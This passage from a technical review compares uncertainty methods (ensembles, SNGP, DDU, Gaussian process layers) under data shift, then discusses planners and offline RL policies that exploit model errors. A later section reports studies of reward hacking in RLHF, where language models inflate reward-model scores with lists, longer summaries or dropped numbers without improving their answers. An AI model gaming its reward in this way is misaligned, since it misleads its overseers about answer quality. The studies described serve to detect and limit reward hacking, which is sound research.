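Neither half of SNGP improved calibration on corrupted images by itself, but the combination reduced ECE from 0.153 to 0.090. That nearly matched the ensemble at a sixth of its running time. However, the ensemble was 3.3 percentage points more accurate on these images and had a better NLL. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, SNGP had a lower ECE than the ensemble (0.117 against 0.138) but again a worse NLL (2.63 against 2.28). SNGP's predictions under corruption were therefore clearly worse than the ensemble's, and comparing ECE alone would miss this.

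SNGP was the better detector on both sets of unknown images. However, Liu and colleagues chose a detection score that they found worked better for distance-aware models, which may account for part of the lead.

They also tested a chatbot task in which fine-tuned BERT networks had to recognise requests for 150 services and detect requests for anything else. SNGP scored 0.880 on detection, the ensemble 0.862 and a single network 0.757. The ensemble had the best NLL, at 1.06, versus 1.22 for SNGP and 3.56 for the single network. Averaging fine-tuned text networks can therefore help a lot when the test includes unknown requests, even though it barely helped in Seligmann and colleagues' tests on shifted text from known classes.

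In their 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and out-of-distribution detection, with close to the computation of a single network. They add that it misses the uncertainty between separate solutions. SNGP's variance covers only the weights of its last layer, but a network trained from another starting point might have learned different features.

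### Distance is a poor guide to mistakes

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether distance-aware methods remain useful as data shift gradually. They concluded that most were poorly calibrated, using "calibrated" in an unusual sense to describe how well a method's uncertainty score separates wrong predictions from right ones. They could not compute ECE because DUQ and DDU output distances or densities instead of probabilities.

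They corrupted CIFAR images and street photographs at five strengths. They also trained networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator, then tested them as the sun set and the rain grew heavier. The networks labeled every pixel in the street and driving scenes. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong from right predictions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Simulated driving |
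|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse everywhere than the entropy of an ordinary network. On the simulated drives it was worse than chance, so its uncertainty tended to be slightly higher for pixels that the network labelled correctly than for those it got wrong. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is right. For example, a road at dusk may have unusual features but still be easy to recognise, and a familiar scene can contain an object that is hard to classify.

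The test puts DDU at somewhat of a disadvantage, because DDU's density score is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, while the ordinary softmax is used to measure ambiguity between known classes. In the same study, the distance-aware methods were competitive at detecting unknown classes. But the result still matters to anyone who wants to use feature density to decide which predictions to trust.

SNGP performed much better, probably because its uncertainty comes from its predicted probabilities. Postels and colleagues write that it consistently beat ordinary entropy, although their figures for simulated driving show a tie. Comparing AUROC between models that make different mistakes can be misleading, but their second measure, which adjusts for accuracy, gave the same order as AUROC on CIFAR-10, with 0.833 for the ensemble, 0.766 for SNGP and 0.708 for ordinary entropy.

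Constraining the features more strongly in DUQ, DDU and SNGP did not reliably improve the ranking of mistakes. The researchers suspect these constraints preserve the wrong distance. Spectral normalization preserves straight-line distance between inputs, which has little to do with meaning for images.

### Satellite images under cloud

In their August 2026 study of cloudy satellite images, Lehmann and colleagues also tried temperature scaling and a Gaussian process layer, fitting both on clean images only. The table shows average ECE at the third of five cloud levels. The ensemble figures are calculated from the changes the study lists for each network.

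| Last layer | Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images | Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.400 | 0.241 |
| Single, with temperature scaling | 0.403 | 0.251 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, made no useful difference. At the fifth level, the ensembles lowered ECE by 0.18 for OLMo-Base but raised it by 0.02 for MobileNetV3.

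The Gaussian process layer roughly halved the signed error under heavy cloud, with about the same accuracy. It also raised ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108 and took longer to train. If the error on clean images was underconfidence, a method that lowered confidence on every image would produce the same changes in calibration. Comparing the layer with temperature scaling, at a temperature high enough to give the same ECE on clean images, would show whether the layer responds specifically to cloud.

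The pretrained networks in this experiment had nothing to keep them from squashing distances between inputs, so the experiment did not test SNGP. The layer also used a linear kernel, which measures similarity as the product hᵀh′. The layer's variance therefore depends on the size and direction of the features, not on how close they are to the training examples. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a distance-based kernel, but the fits were unstable for several networks.

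Their analysis of the features suggests why a new last layer can give only limited help. They compared how the images' features were arranged before and after corruption, using an index that is 1 if the arrangement stays the same. The index averaged 0.82 for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those pretrained on photographs. The first group was also more overconfident. In 14% of its predictions, the image's features had moved a lot but the network was wrong and highly confident, compared with 6% in the second group.

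Across all 15 combinations of corruption and strength, networks with more rigid features tended to lose more calibration. The evidence is only correlational, and Panopticon had rigid features but was the least overconfident network. The index also ignores movement that all images share, so a rigid network's features could still have moved far from the training data as a group. A distance score might detect that movement even when confidence does not change. Lehmann and colleagues consider such scores more promising than confidence for deciding when to abstain, but did not test them.

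### Car bodies of a new shape

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared a Gaussian process layer with a five-member ensemble. The networks predicted the results of slow simulations of the air pressure and friction on a car's surface. The researchers trained them on fastbacks, which have a sloping rear, and tested them on fastbacks, notchbacks, which are fairly close in shape, and estate cars, which are less so. They used 100 separate fastbacks to rescale each method's intervals.

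| Measure | Gaussian process layer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, fastbacks, before rescaling | 90.0% | 68.1% |
| Coverage, fastbacks, rescaled | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Coverage, estates, rescaled | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| NLL, estates, rescaled | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty and error within an estate | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| AUROC for telling notchbacks from fastbacks | 0.51 | 0.56 |
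| AUROC for telling estates from fastbacks | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The Gaussian process layer was better at finding the parts of a car where the prediction was wrong, while the ensemble was better at flagging estates as unfamiliar and kept its coverage on them. Neither method could flag notchbacks. The Gaussian process layer was a reasonable choice for locating errors because it needed one network instead of five, but it was a poor choice for flagging unfamiliar designs.

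Little of the layer's success came from distance. The layer added a learned estimate of the remaining error to its distance-based variance, and the distance-based part's standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total. Used alone, that part separated estates from fastbacks with an AUROC of 0.68. The ensemble members predicted no variance of their own, which helps explain why their intervals were so narrow before rescaling. Tangsali and colleagues also warn that feature collapse would leave the Gaussian process unable to detect unfamiliar inputs.

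Two further tests did not include an ensemble. On aircraft wing sections at unusual angles to the wind, the distance-based variance detected these cases well, with an AUROC of 0.91. But after rescaling on familiar angles, the typical error was 4.7 times what the intervals implied, so recognising a shift does not guarantee wide enough intervals. In simulated car crashes, the typical error at selected points inside the car was 59.5 mm for the network with a Gaussian process layer and 31.6 mm for an ordinary network, so the layer can make predictions worse.

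The strongest recent result for a single model uses a flow model, which turns random noise into a forecast in small steps, instead of distance from the training data. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) trained the model to take a crooked path when its input had been slightly altered, and used the crookedness as a warning. This method detected artificial hot spots on temperature maps with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.863 for the variance of a three-member ensemble. However, the squared error of the ensemble's forecasts was about 18% lower. Training on altered inputs may also prepare the model better for artificial anomalies than for natural ones.

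### Choosing one or both

An ensemble is better when accuracy on shifted data matters most and the user can run several networks. SNGP suits devices that have time to run only one network per input, especially if unknown classes are a bigger danger than degraded images of known ones. A user who only needs to detect unfamiliar inputs can fit DDU's density to an already trained network, although a network trained without spectral normalization is more prone to feature collapse. Distance can also help when the network design makes ensemble members too similar, as with the graph Gaussian process that predicted traffic speeds better than an ensemble.

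Combining the methods makes sense when the main worry is that ensemble members will agree confidently when they shouldn't. Liu and colleagues report that SNGP and ensembling have complementary benefits. Based on the CIFAR-10 timings, an ensemble of SNGPs would take about 60% longer per image than an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Its temperature needs to be refitted, because averaging and the shrunken logits both lower confidence. Keeping the existing ensemble and adding a distance score computed from the features of one or more members takes less computation.

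How much distance adds depends on why the ensemble members agree. It can flag an input far from the training data even when all the members extrapolate in the same direction, but it is much less useful when they share a shortcut. In the earlier X-ray example, the healthy training patients are at (0, 0) and the sick ones, who all came through the emergency ward, are at (1, 3). A sick patient from another ward is at (1, 0), which is 1 unit from the healthy patients and 3 from the sick ones, so a distance-based model would also tend to call this patient healthy. Distance cannot help if the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same.

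To measure the benefit, the user can set the distance threshold so that it flags 5% of familiar inputs, then count how many of the ensemble's unanimous errors it catches on labelled shifted cases. If it catches 140 of 280, it halves the number that go undetected. The user should also count the correct unanimous answers it flags, because a new scanner can move every image away from the training data without making the predictions wrong.

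## Keeping planners and policies from exploiting ensemble errors

A planner tends to select inputs that its model gets wrong, whereas the X-rays given to a hospital's ensemble are not selected for the ensemble's errors. The planner uses its model to predict how well each of many possible plans would turn out, then carries out the one with the best prediction. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it, and a longer search finds more overrated plans.

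### The best-looking of 1,000 plans

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and each plan's predicted value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner chooses the plan with the highest prediction, which is the one with the largest error. That error is about 3.2 on average, so the model overestimates the chosen plan even though its predictions are unbiased. The average overestimate would be about 1.5 with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million.

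How much an ensemble helps depends on how far its members' errors coincide. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for the variance of an averaged error. If each of M members has errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² (1/M + ρ(M − 1)/M).

With five members and independent errors, the variance of the ensemble's mean error is 0.2. The standard deviation falls to 0.45, and the ensemble overrates the chosen plan by only about 1.4. If the members share 80% of their error variance, ρ is 0.8 and the variance is 0.84, so the ensemble still overrates the chosen plan by about 3.0. Even an ensemble with an unlimited number of such members would overrate it by 2.9.

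When all plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing by choosing an overrated one. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the best plan is worth 3.2 more than the average.

| Predictor | Variance of its error | Overrating of the chosen plan, equal plans | True value of the chosen plan, unequal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
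| One member | 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Five members, independent errors | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Five members, 80% of error variance shared | 0.84 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

In the last row, the members' predictions for a plan typically spread by only 0.4, although the ensemble overrates the chosen plan by 3.0. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement cannot remove this shared error, because in this example the members disagree no more about overrated plans than about underrated ones. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to a plan's true value and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish a good plan from one that every member overrates.

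A penalty can help when errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose half of the 1,000 plans resemble the training data and have errors a tenth as large as the rest. Without a penalty, the planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan. Subtracting λ times the members' standard deviation from each plan's predicted value can make it choose a familiar one instead. If each plan had the disagreement typical of its group, this would require a λ of about 1.5 when the members' errors are independent and about 7 when they are 80% shared. Disagreement can therefore show which plans are riskier while greatly understating the risk.

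### Learning to act from recorded experience

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Model-based methods first learn a dynamics model, or world model, which predicts the next state and often the reward. They then use simulated sequences of steps, called rollouts, to plan or to train the policy. Offline methods have only a fixed set of recorded experience, so they cannot check the model's prediction about an action by trying it in the real environment.

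*RENEW* (2026) explains that the model is unreliable outside the recorded data, and that a policy optimised for simulated reward will exploit those unreliable predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. A relaxed form of exploitation can be avoided, but only within a limited planning horizon. Ensembles can therefore make exploitation rarer or less harmful, but they can't rule it out.

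### Four uses of an ensemble

PETS (Chua et al., 2018) plans with an ensemble of dynamics models. For each candidate sequence of actions, it simulates many rollouts, with different members predicting the steps, and scores the sequence by its average reward. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it actually reaches. Averaging reduces errors peculiar to one member, as in the example of the 1,000 plans, but PETS doesn't lower a sequence's score when members disagree.

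MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues (2020), trains a policy offline and replaces the predicted reward r with

r − λu,

where u is the ensemble's uncertainty about the step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3, and another has a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 0.5 the first action scores higher, at 8.5 against 7.75. With λ = 1 the second does, at 7.5 against 7.

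A large enough predicted reward can still outweigh MOPO's penalty. MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) instead ends a rollout with a large negative reward as soon as two ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. The policy therefore learns to avoid regions where the members disagree this much, even if the predicted rewards there are high.

EDAC (An et al., 2021) trains an ensemble of critics instead of a dynamics model. Critics are networks that estimate the total future reward of taking an action in a given state, and EDAC uses the lowest estimate. With five critics whose errors are independent and have standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate is on average 1.2 below the true value. If the critics share 80% of their error variance, it is on average only 0.5 below, which is little protection against an error of 3. EDAC therefore adds a term to the training loss that makes the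 critics respond differently to small changes in the action, so that fewer critics are needed.

### What to subtract, and how much

In theory, MOPO's penalty should be at least as large as the harm the model's error can do, but in practice u is an estimate, and methods compute it differently. The original MOPO uses the largest noise level that any member predicts, MOReL uses the largest difference between two members, and many later methods use the standard deviation of the members' predictions. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared such penalties on the kind of shifted data a policy generates when it trains inside a model. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) cites their work as evidence that disagreement penalties track the true error inconsistently. Lu and colleagues also found that the choice of penalty interacts with the number of members and the length of the rollouts.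 Tuning these settings together produced much better policies than the hand-tuned values in earlier papers.

Predicted noise is a risky choice of u because a small change in the training loss can make it meaningless. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found this in a world model for a four-legged robot. The loss there draws a sample from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and squares its distance from the observed value y. The expected loss is

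(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the data are. In the released model, the predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the actual one-step error. The released system computes its penalty from disagreement instead, so this flaw does not reach the policy.

The strength of the penalty matters as much as its form. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained policies for this robot with different values of the penalty weight λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in simulation, but under the true dynamics the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, ineffective movements. A value of 1 worked well. The failures at low λ could not be predicted from the simulated rewards, so choosing λ takes some trials outside the learned model.

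### Disagreement in learned world models

Singh tested the robot model's disagreement on 20 separate stretches of recorded walking. The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, which was better than counting how many steps ahead each prediction was. But the disagreement was far too small. If it were the right size and the errors were normally distributed, 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. The table shows the actual share over 100 steps.

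| Ensemble | Starting point of each member's next prediction | Outcomes within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared trunk | The ensemble's average | 4.6% |
| Released model, shared trunk | The member's own prediction | 33% |
| Retrained models, shared trunk | The member's own prediction | 42% to 46% |
| Retrained models, separate networks | The member's own prediction | 48% to 60% |

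Part of the shortfall arises because the released code feeds every member the ensemble's average prediction at each step, so errors build up but differences between members do not. Letting each member continue from its own predictions closed about three quarters of the gap between disagreement and error on a logarithmic scale. Another part arises because the five members share one recurrent network, or trunk, and 89% of their weights, so they can differ only in how they use the trunk's output. Separate networks did better but still covered too few outcomes. The 60% figure comes from only four stretches of walking, and the 48% figure from three-member ensembles tested on 20 stretches.

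The released model's disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger to give the right coverage at one step, 31 times larger over 100 steps and 42 times larger over 368. No single factor can therefore turn the disagreement into margins of error for every horizon, although MOPO's penalty applies to one step at a time, so a larger λ could make up for a constant shortfall. Singh also fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. Close to 68% of outcomes then fell within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two, instead of 95%, because large errors were too common. Results were mixed on episodes the models had not trained on. Singh trained no policies, so it is unknown how much the wrong scale harms the robot's behaviour.

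Disagreement can fail even to rank errors when actions are unfamiliar. Vakalis tested disagreement among five world models that predict future image features of a simulated running robot. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. A planner's actions are not random, but optimisation can also move them away from the training data, and the disagreement penalty is then least informative for the actions where it is most needed.

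Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for these five models. When Vakalis applied the same combined score, without refitting it, to two other kinds of world model, the rank correlation fell from 0.776 with disagreement alone to 0.756 in one, and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other. Anyone who uses a combined score therefore needs to check it on their own model.

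### Errors at the edge of reach

Model errors may not be the main reason offline policies fail. Sims and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned dynamics in existing methods with the true dynamics. The policies should have improved, but training collapsed.

The explanation lies in how a critic learns. After an action a in state s leads to reward r and state s′, where the policy would choose a′, training moves the critic's estimate towards

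Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. Rollouts usually start from recorded states and last only a few steps, because model errors accumulate. Some states are therefore reachable only at the very last step. They appear in the formula as s′ but never as s, so training uses the critic's estimates there without ever correcting them. If the critic overrates such a state, the error spreads back to earlier states, and the policy learns to head towards it.

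Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. With perfect dynamics, all members of a dynamics ensemble agree, so a penalty on their disagreement is zero even where the critic is badly wrong. They conclude that earlier penalties worked mainly by suppressing these value errors, not by correcting for a wrong model. Their remedy is a pessimistic ensemble of critics, similar to EDAC's.

Longer rollouts are another remedy. If a rollout lasts H steps, the estimate at its start is

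r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(last state).

If the critic overrates the last state of a rollout by 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the resulting error in the value estimate at the start is 95 for a rollout of 5 steps, 37 for 100 steps and less than 1 for 500. Longer rollouts make the estimate depend much more on the dynamics model's predictions, so they only help if the model stays accurate for that long.

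### Doing without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEUBAY, a method that builds on this idea. NEUBAY trains 100 dynamics models and samples one for each rollout, so the policy trains in many possible versions of the environment. The policy has a memory and can infer from the first few steps which version it is in. NEUBAY applies no penalty for uncertainty, but it ends a rollout when disagreement among the models exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. Its rollouts often last hundreds of steps.

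Penalizing a policy for ensemble uncertainty can keep it from finding a better option. In a simple example, the recorded data cover only one of two slot machines, and that machine pays out half the time. The ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the other machine, so a policy with a large penalty never plays it. A policy trained without the penalty tries the unknown machine a few times and then keeps to the better one. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. This comparison assumes that a bad try does little harm, which is true at a slot machine but often not for a walking robot.

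On 12 datasets of simulated walking and running robots, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, on a scale where 100 is the level of an expert policy. The best method with explicit conservatism scored 83.6, EDAC 76.0 and MOPO 70.3. The next table shows what happened when Ni and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard: 100 members, no penalty | 80.1 |
| 5 members | 65.9 |
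| Small penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 |
| Large penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 |
| Rollouts end at a level of disagreement that 1% of the recorded data exceed | 45.1 |
| Rollouts end at a level that 10% of the recorded data exceed | 22.5 |

The drop in the last two rows came with severely inflated value estimates, as expected from the edge-of-reach argument. Ending rollouts too cautiously did much more harm than leaving out the penalty. These are averages, though, and results varied widely between datasets. On one dataset for a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. NEUBAY was also weak on medium-quality data that cover few situations, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. Ni and colleagues tuned some settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common practice but impossible for a truly offline user.

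Other researchers have recently tried to make policies moderately cautious. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) average over the ensemble's k most pessimistic dynamics models, giving more weight to those with lower values. A larger k makes the policy less cautious. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the penalty. They give more weight to dynamics models that fit the current critic's estimates and limit how far the policy can change at each update. Because the weights depend on how well the models fit the critic instead of recorded outcomes, an overly optimistic critic could lead to more weight on models that are also too optimistic.

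How pessimistic a policy should be also depends on the conditions it will face. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most pessimistic policies did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic ones did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The method therefore keeps several policies and chooses among them during real use. Choosing requires enough safe real-world experience to tell which policy is working.

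### Reward models for language models

A similar problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. Reward hacking occurs when the language model raises the predicted reward without improving its answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

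In the classic study, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not. All the reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons. But when one was used to pick the best of several answers, the others with the same pretraining also overrated that answer, while those with different pretraining scored it clearly lower.

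Eisenstein and colleagues then used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the picking. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining therefore added more than averaging fine-tuned copies did, but it is too expensive for most users.

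Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every member shared. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality. Rewarding factual accuracy instead made them shorter and removed numbers, which reduces the chance of mistakes but makes the summaries less useful. All five members rewarded these changes, so measuring disagreement between them gave no protection.

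How to combine the scores mattered much less than how the members differed. The plain average usually did about as well as the median or the average minus the standard deviation, and the minimum did worse overall. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules are versions of one formula. If member m gives reward rₘ, the combined reward is

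−β ln( (1/M) Σₘ exp(−rₘ/β) ).

A very large β gives the average reward, a β close to 0 gives the lowest, and values in between give roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. If four members give an answer a reward of 2 and the fifth gives it −3, the average is 1, the lowest is −3, and β = 1 gives −1.4, but no choice of β can correct an error that all five share.

Before combining reward models, the user has to put their scores on a common scale. Preference data determine only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so one member might score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another does. The ensemble's minimum score would then never come from the higher-scoring member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two answers' scores near zero.

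Newer results are similar. Afrin and Shihab used panels of up to five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a small language model had written to each of a set of school maths problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model. More elaborate combinations scored 9.2% to 10.8%, and none was clearly better or worse than the average. On average, panels of five beat single reward models by 2.8 percentage points and inflated the scores of the chosen answers less.

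In a separate test, panels of four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By the variance formula, the typical error of their average was about 18% smaller than a single model's, while four independent models would have halved it. A user who counts votes without measuring how much the errors overlap will expect far more protection than the panel gives.

### Testing what the optimiser chose

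Testing how well an ensemble withstands optimisation requires comparing its predicted values for the plans, actions or answers the optimiser selects with results from outside the ensemble, such as supervised trials, a trusted simulator or human ratings. Accuracy on randomly chosen inputs does not measure this. Repeating the comparison at several levels of search shows whether more search still helps. The following figures are invented for a planner, with 100 of its choices tested at each level.

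| Plans compared | Predicted value of the choice | Actual value | Overrating | Members' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 1.0 |

If the errors followed the simple model of equal plans, the overrating would grow only from about 1.5 to 2.5 and then 3.2 times their standard deviation. Here it grows sixteenfold, so the longer search reaches plans with much larger errors. Disagreement between the ensemble members hardly changes, so they share most of the added error, and a moderate penalty on disagreement would not remove it. This operator should compare about 100 plans, even though comparing 1,000 finds a plan with a much better predicted outcome.

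The outside results must also be reliable. Afrin and Shihab point out that random noise in a reference rating looks exactly like an error that all members share, because it shifts every member's measured error by the same amount. To solve this, the tester can measure the members' errors against two references with independent noise and compute the covariance between the two sets of errors, in which the noise cancels out on average. Finding independent references can be hard. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

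The main safeguards limit different errors, so each needs its own test.

| Safeguard | What it can limit | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing fewer plans, or penalising departures from recorded behaviour | All errors, including shared ones | Relax the limit in steps and find where actual results peak |
| Members with different pretraining | Errors that come from one pretrained network | Have models left out of the ensemble score the optimiser's choices |
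| A penalty on disagreement | Errors that come with disagreement | Measure its rank correlation with the error on the policy's own actions |
| Pessimistic critics or longer rollouts | Overrated values at the end of rollouts | Compare estimated with actual total reward |
| Fixed limits on speed, force or answer length | Choices that break a known rule | Count how often the optimiser runs into each limit |

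A held-out model is useful only if it does not share the ensemble's flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more reward hacking when they judged answers with a language model that had not been trained on the same preference data. Comparing the answers' length and frequency of lists with those in the human data would also have revealed several of the hacks they found, without any uncertainty estimate.

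For dynamics models, the tester should also check whether the model predicts the effect of changing an action, because planners rely on this. Vakalis started a simulated running robot and its world model from the same state, made the same changes to the actions in both, and compared the results five steps later. For three world models of one design, the predicted effect on the robot's speed was less accurate than assuming no effect, although the models represented the robot's current speed reasonably well. Of five released models of another kind, the largest was among the best at predicting reward, but its planning performance collapsed.

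If training fails in a simulated task, replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones helps find the cause. If the policy then succeeds, the dynamics model caused the failure, and a better ensemble or a stronger penalty may help. If it still fails, the critics and the rollout length are the first things to check.
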